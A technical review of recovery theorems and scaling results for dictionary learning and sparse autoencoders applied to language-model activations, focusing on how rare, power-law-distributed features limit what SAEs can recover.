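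No one knows how to obtain a suitable starting dictionary for a language model. Suppose every guess had a cosine of 0.5 with its true atom and were otherwise random. The separation condition would then require the similarity between each guess and every wrong atom to be at most about 0.027, but with so many pairs, the largest similarity would again be about 0.17. A random start is much worse, since its guesses typically have a cosine of about 0.02 with their own atoms.

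The number of active atoms also varies from token to token. If the atoms of the example dictionary switch on independently, only about one token in eight has exactly ten active atoms. Thresholding misses three atoms on a token with thirteen and wrongly activates three on a token with seven. For a very rare atom, such false detections could easily outnumber the true ones.

Random signs are a poor model of properties that are either absent or present to some positive degree. When all coefficients are positive, the products of different coefficients no longer cancel, and the update for atom j also contains every other atom in proportion to how often it occurs with j. The theorem limits this effect by assuming that atoms occur almost independently. That assumption would not hold for a text feature representing a particular chemical reaction, which would rarely occur without a feature for chemistry.

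Real activation vectors contain parts that no sparse combination of atoms explains, and some features are probably stronger than others. Ruetz and Schnass leave noise, separate coefficient distributions for different atoms, and supports in which certain atoms tend to occur together for future work. Even without noise, more data improves accuracy only up to a limit under their conditions, because a few supports contain atoms so similar that thresholding cannot identify them. The stronger condition 2Sμ < 1, where S is the number of active atoms and μ is the coherence, removes this limit. For ten active atoms, it requires a coherence below 0.05.

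### Why the rarest atom sets the bound for all

If an otherwise easy dictionary gains one atom that occurs once in a trillion tokens, the frequency factor in the proved bound rises to 10³⁶, even though the other atoms are as easy to find as before.

The proof has this property because it treats the dictionary as a whole. It divides each atom's update by a power of that atom's frequency and bounds all the results by the worst one. The error measure includes the largest distance over all atoms. Every iteration also requires all guesses to be good, because thresholding compares each sample with the whole dictionary, and one bad guess can displace a correct atom from the estimated support.

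For the frequent atoms, this last dependence is probably weak. A rare atom can hide a common one only in the few samples where it occurs, unless its guess has moved toward a direction that responds to other atoms. A theorem on partial recovery would have to prove this. It would guarantee recovery of every atom above a cutoff frequency, with a number of samples that depends on the cutoff and not on π_min. With a cutoff of one in a million, the cubic factor would be 10¹⁸ and the expected factor 10⁹.

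Such a theorem would have to treat the atoms below the cutoff as noise, which the 2023 model does not include. This noise would be substantial in the example dictionary, where nearly 3 of the 10 atoms active at an average token are rarer than one in a million. The theorem would also need a starting condition that applies only to the frequent atoms, and it would have to describe what happens to the remaining guesses. These might duplicate frequent atoms or settle on mixtures of rare ones, as in Schnass's experiment, and the user would need some way to tell them from recovered atoms.

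Ruetz and Schnass planned to analyse convergence "for most but not all atoms", but for a different reason. A random starting dictionary rarely satisfies the separation condition for every atom, but it may satisfy it for most, and they expect those atoms to converge. Such a theorem would guarantee convergence for atoms with good starting guesses, whether frequent or rare. It does not seem to have appeared. In July 2026, the newest preprint on the group's publication list at the University of Innsbruck was still the 2023 paper, and the first journal article listed, from 2025, was about compressed sensing.

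### A few uniform samples among many arbitrary ones

Five years before that theorem, Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan (2018) relaxed uniform usage in another way in *Towards Learning Sparsely Used Dictionaries with Arbitrary Supports*. In their semirandom model, a fraction β of the samples has random supports in which every atom is equally frequent. An adversary sees these supports and then chooses the supports of all other samples, each with at most S atoms. The coefficients still have random signs, and the algorithm's input does not indicate which samples have random supports.

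Because the fraction β can be very small, the frequencies in the whole dataset can be extremely unequal, and atoms can occur together in almost any pattern. Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan prove that a polynomial-time algorithm still recovers every atom of an incoherent dictionary. The number of samples it uses is polynomial in d, K, S and 1/β, and S may be as large as about √d when K is not much larger than d.

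Their algorithm depends on a test for whether a unit vector z is an atom. The test computes the absolute inner product of z with every sample. If z is an atom and the coefficients are ±1, the results are close to 1 for samples that contain the atom and close to 0 for the rest. If z lies halfway between two atoms, a sample that contains only one of them gives about 0.71, which is close to neither 0 nor 1, so the test rejects z. The test requires each atom to appear often enough in samples that contain none of any given handful of other atoms. The number of samples it needs grows only linearly with 1/π_min, but also includes a factor of S²·d·K².

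To find candidates for the test, the algorithm picks a few samples and takes a weighted average of the whole dataset, where each sample's weight is the product of its inner products with the picked samples. If the picked samples all contain the same atom, the average can point towards that atom. But this works only for atoms whose frequency is close to the highest in the dataset. After finding these atoms, the algorithm uses them to select a subset of the data in which one of the undiscovered atoms is the most frequent, then repeats the search.

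This selection makes usage more equal without recognising the rare atom in advance, but it can discard most of the rare atom's occurrences. In the example dictionary with independent activations, the one-in-a-million atom becomes the most frequent only after one removes nearly all samples that contain any of the roughly 530,000 more common atoms. About one token in 1,900 contains none of them, which leaves about 4 million of 8 billion tokens. The rare atom occurs about four times in those 4 million tokens, compared with 8,000 times in the full dataset.

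The uniform part of the data guarantees each atom a minimum frequency of β·S/K, alongside varied other atoms. If the adversary never uses a rare atom, all of its occurrences come from the uniform part. With 100 million atoms and ten active per sample, 100 occurrences would require about a billion uniform samples. The semirandom model therefore doesn't reduce the number of occurrences needed to recover any atom. Its strength is that the rest of the data can have any supports.

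A power-law dataset probably does not contain a hidden uniform part of useful size. Judging by frequencies alone, up to a nineteenth of the example data could be uniform, since the rarest atom is 19 times rarer than average. But 99.5 percent of the atoms are rarer than one in a million, so most uniform supports would consist entirely of such atoms. If activations are independent, only about one token in 4 million has exactly ten active atoms that are all this rare. A dataset of 8 billion tokens would contain about 1,900 such tokens, far short of a billion. The theorem also divides the permitted number of active atoms by a power of K/d, and K/d is about 43,000 in 2,304 dimensions. Unless the exponent is very small, the theorem would not allow even one active atom per token.

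Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan's semirandom result already allowed very unequal frequencies in the data as a whole, which qualifies Ruetz and Schnass's claim to have the first theorem for unequal usage. Their 2023 theorem does appear to be the first that needs no uniform part, and it applies to commonly used algorithms. But it requires atoms to switch on almost independently, whereas the semirandom result allows arbitrary dependence outside the uniform part.

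## Checking the frequency conditions in sparse-autoencoder proofs

Ruetz and Schnass's theorem allows unequal frequencies, but it applies to alternating minimisation, whereas language-model researchers usually train SAEs by gradient descent. Two theorems about SAEs state explicit conditions on frequencies. Chen and colleagues proved in 2025 that a simplified training rule recovers every atom if none is much rarer than the most common one. In 2026, Peng and colleagues considered any sparse dictionary that reconstructs the data nearly as well as its size permits, regardless of the training method. They proved that such a dictionary contains every atom that is frequent enough compared with the atoms it has no room for.

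### How a latent's bias sets its activation frequency

In the SAE that Chen and colleagues analyse, the encoder and decoder share one direction w for each latent. The latent is active when the inner product of w with the sample, plus a bias b, is positive. Lowering b makes the latent active less often.

Bias adaptation controls how often each latent is active by adjusting its bias. Gradient descent updates the directions but not the biases. At regular intervals, the algorithm counts how many recent samples activated each latent. It lowers the bias of any latent that exceeded its target frequency p and raises the bias of any latent that was active on fewer than one sample in a million.

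The theorem covers a simpler version in which all latents share one fixed negative bias. The atoms are random directions with normally distributed entries, and the algorithm rescales every w to length 1 after each step. The inner products are then approximately normal with mean 0 and variance 1, so p is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds −b. A bias of −2.33 gives a target of 0.01, and −4.75 gives one in a million.

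### Why small outputs make the latents independent

In ordinary training, latents affect one another through the reconstruction error, which is the sample minus the combined output of all latents. Chen and colleagues multiply the output by a factor that shrinks to zero, and scale up the gradient to compensate. In the limit, the error is just the sample, and each latent's update is a weighted sum of the samples that activate it, with more weight on stronger activations. No other latent appears in this sum, so each latent evolves independently of the others.

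The update resembles the oracle average used earlier to count occurrences, except that the latent selects its own samples and at first selects mostly wrong ones. It improves because samples containing an atom similar to w tend to activate it more strongly. Ignoring noise and constant factors, the proof bounds the cosine similarity a between the latent and atom i by

1/a_new ≤ 1 + (p/(d·π_i)) · (1/a_old).

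With a target p of 0.001, a dimension d of 2,304 and an atom that occurs once in 100,000 samples (π_i = 0.00001), the multiplier p/(d·π_i) is about 0.043. A typical random starting cosine of 0.02 then rises to about 0.32 after one step, 0.88 after two and 0.95 after three.

Treating the latents as independent simplifies the proof but requires an enormous number of them. Many latents can converge to the same atom, so there must be enough random starting directions for every atom to have one unusually close to it by chance. If the S active atoms in each sample have equal coefficients, the proof needs on the order of K·(1/p)^S latents. With K = 384 atoms, S = 3 active per sample and a target of p = 0.01, that is 384 million. Chen and colleagues recovered atoms in a simulation of this size with only 1,024 latents because they let the latents interact. Once one latent has learned an atom, its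 output removes that atom from the error, and the gradient stops pulling other latents towards it.

An atom needs far fewer latents if its coefficient is sometimes large. If each sample's coefficient vector has norm 1, and a large enough share of an atom's occurrences have a coefficient of at least h, the exponent is 1/h² instead of S. With ten active atoms, the exponent falls from 10 to 4 for an atom whose coefficient is at least one half often enough.

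### The feature-balance condition

Under its conditions, the theorem guarantees with high probability that every atom gets its own latent. The cosine similarity between them tends to 1 as K grows, and the number of steps does not grow with K. The condition on frequencies, which Chen and colleagues call feature balance, is

π_i/π_max ≥ 1/polylog(K) for every atom i.

Here π_max is the frequency of the most common atom, and polylog(K) stands for some fixed power of log K.

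The proof needs this condition to control the part of w that points neither towards the atom nor along the latent's starting direction. At every step, the bound on the ratio of this part to the part along the atom can grow by a factor proportional to π_max/π_i. For the one-in-a-million atom in the example dictionary, π_max/π_i is about 530,000. More data does not reduce this value, because both frequencies stay the same.

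In the example dictionary, π_i/π_max equals 1/i, so an atom satisfies the balance condition if its rank i is at most the polylog factor. If that factor were (ln K)², about the first 340 atoms would qualify. But the theorem does not specify the power, and the number of qualifying atoms depends almost entirely on it.

| Assumed polylog factor | Ranks that satisfy the balance condition | Share of the dictionary |
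|---|---|---|
| ln K | 18 | 0.00002% |
| (ln K)² | 339 | 0.0003% |
| (ln K)³ | 6,250 | 0.006% |
| (ln K)⁴ | 115,000 | 0.1% |
| (ln K)⁵ | 2.1 million | 2.1% |
| (ln K)⁷ | all 100 million | 100% |

The condition is only sufficient, so no row of this table is a limit on what training can recover. It is also asymptotic in K, so the theorem gives no cutoff rank for any particular K. A Zipfian dictionary violates the condition once K is large enough, whatever the power.

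If every atom satisfies the condition, usage is close to uniform, because the frequencies add up to S and no atom can be more than polylog(K) times as frequent as the average. If the polylog(K) factor is 339, the most common of 100 million atoms could occur at most about once in 29,000 tokens. Chen and colleagues also give a version for a single atom, which appears to need balance only for that atom. If so, a few extremely rare atoms would not invalidate the guarantee for common ones, although they do in Ruetz and Schnass's theorem.

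A separate condition on co-occurrence excludes even the common atoms of the example dictionary. Among the samples that contain atom i, the share that also contain any particular other atom must be far below 1/√K, which is one in 10,000 here. If atoms occur independently, this share equals the other atom's frequency. About 5,300 atoms are then too common to meet the condition, so every atom co-occurs too often with at least one of them. In a simulation with 256 atoms in 48 dimensions, recovery fell sharply as the largest such share approached 1/√256, or one in 16.

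The same condition implies a minimum number of occurrences. If atom i occurs m times and another atom is present in at least one of those samples, the other atom's share is at least 1/m. So m must be far above √K, and every atom in the example dictionary must occur far more than 10,000 times. In the oracle calculation, a cosine of 0.9 required 39 occurrences.

### Matching a latent's target to an atom's frequency

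The theorem also restricts the target p. If all atoms have the same frequency π, a latent can learn an atom if p is between π and the smaller of √π and d·π, up to logarithmic factors. The d·π limit applies because the multiplier p/(d·π) in the bound above must be well below 1 for the cosine to rise quickly.

In the later version of their paper, Chen and colleagues call this match "neuron resonance" and test it on synthetic data. With 65,536 atoms, each active in about one of every 22,000 samples, and fewer than 256 dimensions, the SAEs recovered the atoms only when the target was close to the atoms' frequency. With 128 atoms and more dimensions than √K, a much wider range of targets worked.

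Applying the formula to one atom at a time extends it beyond the case of equal frequencies, but it suggests why a single target is not enough. In 2,304 dimensions, an atom that occurs once in a thousand tokens would need a target between 0.001 and about 0.03. The one-in-a-million atom would need a target between 0.000001 and 0.001, and the rarest atom of the example dictionary would need one below about 0.000012.

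Group Bias Adaptation (GBA) therefore divides the latents into groups of equal size with different targets, each a fixed fraction of the previous one. Chen and colleagues used ten groups with targets from 0.1 to 0.001 by default, and later recommended a highest target of 0.5 and a lowest between 0.001 and 0.0001. By the formula, a group with a target of 0.0001 could learn atoms as rare as one in 23 million, which would include the 12 million most frequent atoms in the example dictionary. Because the latents evolve independently in the theorem, the proof extends to several groups. But it requires the same conditions for each group, including feature balance, so the evidence that grouping helps with unequal frequencies comes from experiments.

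GBA's method of counting activations also makes it hard to keep a latent very selective. With batches of 512 samples and a bias update every 50 steps, each count covers about 25,600 samples. A latent that detected the one-in-a-million atom perfectly would be inactive throughout 97 percent of the counts, and the algorithm would raise its bias after each of them. According to the resonance formula, the higher bias would not necessarily stop the latent from learning the right direction. But it would add false activations, so the latent would overestimate the atom's frequency.

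### Simulations with unequal and equal frequencies

Chen and colleagues tested the balance condition on 384 atoms in 100 dimensions, with three active per sample and 1,024 latents. They made half the atoms rarer than the other half and varied the ratio between the two frequencies, keeping the average at about one in 128. With plain bias adaptation and a target of 0.01, recovery fell sharply once the rarer atoms were less than 0.3 times as frequent as the common ones. GBA with four groups still recovered many of the rarer atoms at ratios below 0.1.

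At a ratio of 0.1, these rarer atoms still occur about once in 700 samples, which is not very rare given that the frequencies in the example dictionary span a factor of 100 million. For these atoms, the resonance formula allows targets from about 0.0014 to 0.038. The target of 0.01 is within that range, so a poorly chosen target does not explain why plain bias adaptation had trouble learning them. The balance condition explains this better because it concerns how much the common atoms interfere with learning the rare ones.

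GBA had no clear advantage when the researchers made half of the atoms weaker instead of rarer. In that experiment, with seven active atoms per sample, both methods recovered strong atoms more reliably than weak ones.

The most striking result in the later version of the paper comes from another experiment, which used data with 128 atoms in 42 dimensions and SAEs with 8,192 latents. Half of the samples had three active atoms and the other half had 20. At a cosine threshold of 0.9, GBA recovered all 128 atoms when its targets ranged from 0.001 to 0.5, but only five (3.9 percent) when its targets did not cover the atoms' actual frequency. TopK recovered 98.4 percent with 20 active latents per sample and 23.4 percent with 50.

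Chen and colleagues call these data imbalanced, but every atom had the same frequency, about 0.09, and only the number of active atoms per sample varied. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, gives the unsuccessful targets as 0.001 to 0.01. All of these are below 0.09, so the experiment shows what happens when atoms are more common than the latents' targets. Lamsiyah and colleagues likewise do not count it as evidence about features in the long tail.

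Chen and colleagues also trained SAEs with about 66,000 latents on Qwen2.5-1.5B, using 100 million tokens. GBA reconstructed about as well as TopK at the same sparsity. Across six random seeds, only 0.37 percent of GBA's latents, or about 240, had a match with a cosine above 0.9 in another run, compared with 0.32 percent for TopK. The published percentages imply that nearly all of the GBA matches were among the tenth of latents with the highest maximum activations. SAEs trained with a penalty on total activation were more consistent than GBA by most of the criteria tested. On Gemma-2-2B, GBA kept 97 percent of its latents active and had the lowest feature absorption score among seven methods, but neither measure shows whether it learned rare features.

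### The recovery principle for atomic features

Peng and colleagues' theorem does not depend on a training rule. It concerns a learned dictionary with M latents, where M is smaller than the number of atoms. The average squared error of this dictionary must be within a constant factor of the lowest that M latents can achieve with S active per sample. Let T be the combined frequency of all atoms beyond the M most frequent. The theorem, which Peng and colleagues call the recovery principle, guarantees recovery of every atom with

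π_i ≥ C·T.

The cosine threshold can be any value below 1, and C depends on that threshold, on S and on properties of the distribution, but not on M or K. The theorem also guarantees that one latent's activations identify the samples containing the atom, to any chosen accuracy short of perfect.

The data must be noiseless sums of S atoms with positive coefficients. For any given support, the coefficients must vary over the whole range from 0 to 1, with a probability density that stays between two fixed bounds. No group of 2S atoms may be close to linearly dependent, and the same holds for the learned directions. The error is averaged over the whole distribution rather than a finite dataset, so the theorem doesn't give the number of tokens needed. Peng and colleagues released computer-checked proofs, so the main question is how well these assumptions fit real data.

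### Why the proof allows errors on some supports

The proof starts from a dictionary that contains the M most frequent atoms. On average, this dictionary lacks T of the atoms active in a sample, and its squared error is at most S·T. The learned dictionary's error e is therefore at most a constant times S·T.

The proof then considers each support separately. If the average error for one support is below a fixed threshold δ, some group of S learned directions spans nearly the same space as the S true atoms in that support. The proof then compares many such supports to isolate a single atom. If atom i is the only atom they all contain, the matching groups of learned directions also share exactly one direction, which is close to atom i.

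The proof can ignore supports with an error above δ. If the overall error is e, these supports have a combined probability of at most e/δ. For each other atom k, the proof only needs one remaining support that contains atom i and not k. Such a support exists if e/δ is less than ρ·π_i, where π_i is the frequency of atom i and ρ is the minimum probability that one atom is absent when another is present. The overall error therefore has to be small compared with π_i, the sum of the probabilities of all the supports that contain i. If the proof required a low error on every support, the theorem would be almost useless, because an overall error of e limits the error on a support of probability P only to e/P, and with 100 million atoms nearly every support has a tiny probability.

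Suppose e is 0.000001 and δ is 0.01, so that badly reconstructed supports have a combined probability of at most 0.0001. Take an atom with frequency 0.001, spread evenly over a million supports. Each support has probability one in a billion, so the bound e/P is 1,000, which is too large to be useful for any single support. Even so, at least 90 percent of the atom's occurrences are on well-reconstructed supports, which is enough for this step if ρ is above 0.1.

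With the same error, the badly reconstructed supports could be a hundred times as frequent as the one-in-a-million atom, so they could account for every sample containing that atom. Good average reconstruction is therefore weak evidence about a rare atom unless the error is far below the atom's frequency.

### Applying the recovery principle to a long tail

With a million latents, the missing atoms of the example dictionary have a combined frequency T of about 2.4. No atom can have a frequency above 1, so none would qualify even if C were as small as 1. At C = 1, the most common atom would need about 37 million latents to qualify, and even with 99 million latents, only the 99 most common atoms would qualify. To include the one-in-a-million atom, the learned dictionary could lack at most about 190 of the 100 million atoms.

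The constants in the proof are far larger than 1. For ten active atoms, the proof's formulas give a C above 10^290, and the threshold δ shrinks extremely fast as the number of active atoms grows. We can therefore use the theorem to learn how recovery scales with dictionary size, but not to determine which atoms a particular SAE has recovered.

For a power law with an exponent α above 1, Peng and colleagues derive that at least a constant times M^(1−1/α) of the most frequent atoms are recoverable. With a million latents, M^(1−1/α) is 10 for α = 1.2 and about 64 for α = 1.43. SAEs in their simulations recovered a much larger share of the atoms. They point out that the theorem has to hold for every dictionary with a low enough error, so it does not use what the best dictionaries have in common.

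Rare features are often special cases of common ones, which violates the requirement that either atom can occur without the other. Peng and colleagues prove a second theorem for families of one parent atom and two child atoms, where the parent is active whenever a child is. If a family is frequent enough, some latent activates on nearly the same samples as the parent, and other latents match each child in the same way. The theorem does not guarantee that the learned directions are the true ones. It also requires each child to occur in at least a fixed share of its parent's samples, and the guarantee weakens as that share gets smaller. The theorem would therefore be a poor fit for a feature that represents one chemical reaction and occurs in perhaps one of 10,000 passages about chemistry.

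Peng and colleagues tested the principle on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. The principle predicts that many directions in a small SAE should reappear in every larger one. They compared SAEs with 4,096 latents to five larger SAEs, the largest with 131,072 latents. For Google's Gemini model, 73 percent of the small SAE's directions had a match with a cosine of at least 0.7 in all five larger SAEs, and for Nvidia's Nemotron model, 69 percent did. More frequent latents were more likely to reappear, as the theorem would suggest. But the small SAEs use 32 of their 4,096 latents per text, so the average latent is active in one in 128 texts, and these matches are mostly evidence about common features.

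## Choosing a dictionary size when frequencies follow a power law

An SAE with fewer latents than there are atoms has to leave some atoms out, even with unlimited training data. Training puts the latents where they reduce the loss most, which is usually not on the rare atoms.

### How much loss one latent removes

Suppose the atoms are nearly orthogonal and atom i has a coefficient of size s_i whenever it is active. Leaving out atom i raises the average squared error by π_i·s_i², so the best dictionary with M latents contains the M atoms with the largest values of π_i·s_i². An atom that is active on one in a million tokens with a coefficient of 10 ranks equally with an atom that is active on one in 10,000 tokens with a coefficient of 1.

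A sparsity penalty of λ for each active latent reduces the saving to π_i·(s_i² − λ). If s_i² is below λ, a latent for atom i would increase the loss, so the atom gets no latent, no matter how frequent it is or how large the dictionary is.

With equal coefficients and a million latents, the best SAE for the example dictionary would learn the million most frequent atoms and leave 24 percent of the average squared length unexplained. The next most frequent atom occurs about 4,200 times in 8 billion tokens, which is plenty of data, but no latent is left for it. Experiments by Korznikov and colleagues showed that even having one latent per atom does not guarantee recovery.

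A small dictionary can also merge atoms that occur together. Peng and colleagues illustrate this with three atoms, for pets, dogs and cats. An SAE with one latent learns a mixture of all three that is active for every pet. With two latents, it learns "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", and no latent represents pets in general. With three latents, it can learn all three atoms.

They found this pattern for words that start with "a". In an SAE with 512 latents, one latent was active on 88 to 99 percent of the examples starting with "ab", "ap" or "as". With 2,048 latents, the best latent for the letter was active on only 24 to 39 percent of them, and with 131,072 latents, the best one was active on 93 to 98 percent. A common feature can thus disappear as the dictionary grows and return when it grows further. The dip went away when the smaller SAEs could use as many active latents per text as the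 largest, so an overly strict sparsity limit may be the main cause.

### Concept frequency and dictionary size in Claude 3 Sonnet

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) measured how the size of a dictionary affects which concepts it contains. They trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents on the middle layer of Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet.

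They chose 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. Each concept had a one-word name with few other meanings, so they could estimate its frequency by searching for the word in text similar to the SAEs' training data. To find a latent dedicated to a concept, they gave the language model a prompt that named the concept and took the five latents with the highest activation on the last token. Claude then wrote an explanation of what activates each latent, and a human rater judged whether any explanation identified the concept, or part of it, as the latent's main subject.

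The larger SAEs had latents for rarer concepts. In each SAE, a concept had a 50 percent chance of having its own latent if its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of latents in use. Latents that were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens counted as dead. About 2, 35 and 65 percent of the latents in the three SAEs were dead, which left about 1.0, 2.7 and 12 million in use. In the largest SAE, a concept therefore had a 50 percent chance of having its own latent at a frequency a little under one in 12 million tokens.

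An ideal SAE for the example dictionary would have a similar threshold, at a frequency of 0.53/M, because its M latents would represent the M most frequent atoms. The close agreement is partly luck, because the frequency of a word is not the activation frequency of a feature. Many latents in Claude 3 Sonnet also respond to descriptions of a concept and to its name in other languages, so they are active more often than the English word occurs.

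Templeton and colleagues extrapolate that a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion latents in use. This follows from their rule, but it is 85 times as many as their largest SAE has in use. If 65 percent of the latents were dead, as in that SAE, the dictionary would need almost 3 billion in total. Their count of latents in use is also imprecise, because they count a latent as dead if it is never active in a 10-million-token sample. A latent that is active on average once in 12 million tokens has a 43 percent chance of being counted as dead.

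The relation may also arise partly because Claude represents rare concepts poorly. The SAEs trained on text much like Claude's training data, so a concept that was rare for the SAE was also rare for Claude. But Claude could list all the London boroughs, while the largest SAE had latents for only about 60 percent of them. Information about a concept can be present even if the concept has no latent of its own, because several general latents can identify it together. For example, latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would be enough to specify New York City.

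### How the loss falls as the dictionary grows

*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) derives this kind of relation from a simple model in which each latent serves only one feature and different features occupy orthogonal spaces. The total loss is then the sum, over all features, of each feature's frequency times the loss on its occurrences, so training reduces to deciding how many latents each feature gets. Real SAEs violate these assumptions, for example through absorption, but the researchers accept this for simplicity.

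In the simplest case, every feature is a single atom with a coefficient of 1. Each occurrence of a feature adds 1 to the loss if the feature has no latent, and only the sparsity penalty λ if it has one. Giving the same feature more latents does not lower the loss further. The loss is therefore lowest when the M latents go to the M most frequent features, and adding more latents could then reduce it by at most (1 − λ) times the combined frequency of the remaining features.

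Michaud and colleagues let frequencies fall as i^(-(1+α)). Since α already stands for the whole exponent here, we write a for the amount by which the exponent exceeds 1. Replacing the sum with an integral gives

Σ c·i^(-(1+a)) ≈ (c/a)·M^(-a), where i runs over all ranks above M.

The remaining loss falls as M^(-a). A tenfold increase in latents removes 37 percent of it when a = 0.2 and 63 percent when a = 0.43.

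The formula does not apply to the example dictionary, which has a = 0, because the sum over infinitely many ranks diverges. With K atoms, the missing ones have a combined frequency of about c·ln(K/M). Each tenfold increase in latents then explains about 12 percent more of the average squared length, until every atom has a latent.

### Features that absorb many latents

Some features need more than one direction. The days of the week, for example, lie roughly on a circle in a language model's activation space. Researchers call such a feature a feature manifold. A circle fits in two dimensions, but an SAE can lower its loss by "tiling" it with many latents, each active on a short arc. In an experiment by Michaud and colleagues, a single circle could take up dozens of latents before the loss stopped falling.

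To find the best allocation, they adapt a model from Brill's *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024), which describes how neural networks divide their capacity among parts of the data. Suppose that the loss on each feature falls as n^(-β) when it has n latents. One more latent for feature i then saves about π_i·β·n_i^(-(1+β)). In the best allocation this saving is the same for every feature, because otherwise moving a latent from one feature to another would lower the loss. Solving for n_i gives

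n_i ∝ π_i^(1/(1+β)) ∝ i^(-(1+a)/(1+β)).

If β is larger than a, the allocation falls slowly with rank, and the number of features with at least one latent grows in proportion to M. If β is smaller than a, the most frequent features take a fixed share of the latents at any dictionary size, and the number of features with at least one latent grows only as M^((1+β)/(1+a)). With a = 0.5 and β = 0.05, the most frequent feature takes about a third of all latents, and using ten times as many latents yields only five times as many features.

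Michaud and colleagues also simulated a case with a = 0.5 in which only the most frequent feature is a manifold and all others are single atoms. When β was much smaller than a, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features and used the other 97 million latents on the manifold. This is close to the worst possible result for one such manifold. Setting the savings equal gives about 2.9 million features at β = 0.05, and much smaller or much larger values of β would leave more latents for other features.

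Whether real SAEs have this problem depends on a and β, and neither is well known. Michaud and colleagues measured how latent frequencies fall between ranks 100 and 10,000 in two Gemma Scope SAEs, and found slopes of −0.74 and −0.57. They infer from these that our a is about 0.5 to 0.7. But by their own definition the slope is −(1+a), so a would be between −0.43 and −0.26 and could not exceed β. The exponents of 1.0 to 1.2 measured in other SAEs imply that a is between 0 and 0.2. Tiling itself would distort all these estimates.

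Michaud and colleagues estimated β by training SAEs on artificial manifolds. When the points lay on the surface of a sphere in six to eight dimensions, β was about 0.05, and SAEs could use at least 10,000 latents on the higher-dimensional spheres. When the points' distance from the centre also varied, the loss stopped falling at about two latents per dimension, one for each direction and one for its opposite. Features in language models do seem to vary in strength, so the researchers think this result is probably the strongest argument that manifolds are harmless.

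They also looked for signs of tiling in real SAEs, since latents packed closely on a manifold would have nearly identical directions. Few latents in the Gemma Scope SAEs had such close neighbours. Some SAEs had between 10 and 100 latents with a neighbour at a cosine similarity above 0.97, but in the one SAE they checked, all of these neighbours were dead. They leave open whether real SAEs are in the harmful regime.

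More recent evidence shows that SAEs do spread manifolds over more latents than necessary. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, trained five types of SAE on Llama 3.1 8B, using 500 million tokens. For concepts such as years, colours and temperatures, they added latents to a group one at a time and measured how well the group reproduced the manifold. The reproduction kept improving well after the number of latents exceeded the number of dimensions the manifold occupies. Among the latents for years, some responded to the last digit and others to the decade.

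This counts against the hope that SAEs use only two latents per dimension. But it doesn't show that β is smaller than a, which would require measuring how the number of latents per manifold grows with dictionary size.

Peng and colleagues argue that manifolds are compatible with atoms. In their largest SAE for Gemini's embedding model, the activations of 12 month-related latents were enough to reproduce a curved arrangement of the 366 dates of the year. If months are separate atoms whose activations overlap, then 12 latents for the calendar are not wasted. The researchers picked these latents by inspection, so the example shows only that this explanation is possible.

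### Two explanations for the error that remains

Gao and colleagues found that a power law plus a constant best fitted the reconstruction error of their SAEs. Under this fit, the error levels off above zero, whereas it would keep falling towards zero if every additional latent found a new atom. The constant could come from a very long tail of rare features that no SAE has yet reached, or from structure that a sparse sum of directions cannot express, such as dense noise.

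Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2025), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, split this error into two parts. They took Gemma Scope SAEs of different sizes, all with about 60 active latents per token, and computed the error by subtracting each SAE's reconstruction from the original activation vector. They then fitted the best linear map from the activation vector to the error. The linear error is the part that the map predicts, and the nonlinear error is the rest.

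For an SAE with M latents at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the unexplained share of the variance was about 0.186 + 2.708·M^(-0.317). The nonlinear share stayed near 0.122 at every size. Engels and colleagues attribute the part that shrinks as M grows to features missing from the SAE. The table gives these fitted curves as percentages of total variance.

| Latents | Absent features | Other linear error | Nonlinear error | Total |
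|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 12.5 | 6.4 | 12.2 | 31.1 |
| 131,072 | 6.5 | 6.4 | 12.2 | 25.1 |
| 1,048,576 | 3.3 | 6.4 | 12.2 | 21.9 |
| 10 million (extrapolated) | 1.6 | 6.4 | 12.2 | 20.2 |

Engels and colleagues start from three sources of error: features without a latent, a dense component of the activations, and the SAE's mistakes on features it has learned. A linear map can predict the first two if they occupy directions that the learned features do not use. It should do worse on the SAE's mistakes, because the encoder is nonlinear. They conclude that the nonlinear error, the part the map cannot predict, contains few features without a latent, since it would otherwise shrink as the SAE learns more features.

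Further experiments support a real difference between the linear and nonlinear errors. SAEs trained on the nonlinear error left 59 percent of its variance unexplained, compared with 54 percent for SAEs trained on the linear error, and their latents were about 5 percentage points less interpretable. A better method of computing the coefficients for the same dictionaries lowered the fitted constant from 0.186 to 0.136 but left the nonlinear share almost unchanged, at 0.117. Part of the apparent floor therefore came from the encoder rather than missing features.

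However, the method can misclassify missing atoms when atoms greatly outnumber dimensions. Suppose an SAE reproduces its own atoms perfectly but lacks atoms that make up a share t of the variance, and both groups are spread evenly over all directions. The best linear prediction of the missing part is t times the activation vector, which leaves a share t(1 − t) of the total variance unpredicted. For the example dictionary and a million latents, t is 0.24, so the method would classify 18 percent of the variance as nonlinear error and only 6 percent as linear error, although all of the error would come from missing atoms.

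Engels and colleagues ran into this problem in a test on artificial data. They summed random vectors from a set of 100,000 in 4,000 dimensions, with power-law frequencies, and left some out to imitate missing features. Under their interpretation, the reconstruction and the linear prediction together should explain the same share of variance however many features are missing. Instead, they explained the least when an intermediate fraction of the features was missing, as the expression t(1 − t) implies. The method worked well on data built from a real SAE's outputs, where its estimates of two kinds of added noise correlated with the true amounts at 0.98 and 0.90. The researchers think random vectors imitate language-model activations poorly.

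The measurements do not fit purely random atoms either. With the totals in the table, t(1 − t) is 21 percent for the smallest SAE and 17 percent for the one with a million latents, but the measured value is about 12 percent for both. The error must be more concentrated in particular directions than it would be if it came only from missing random atoms.

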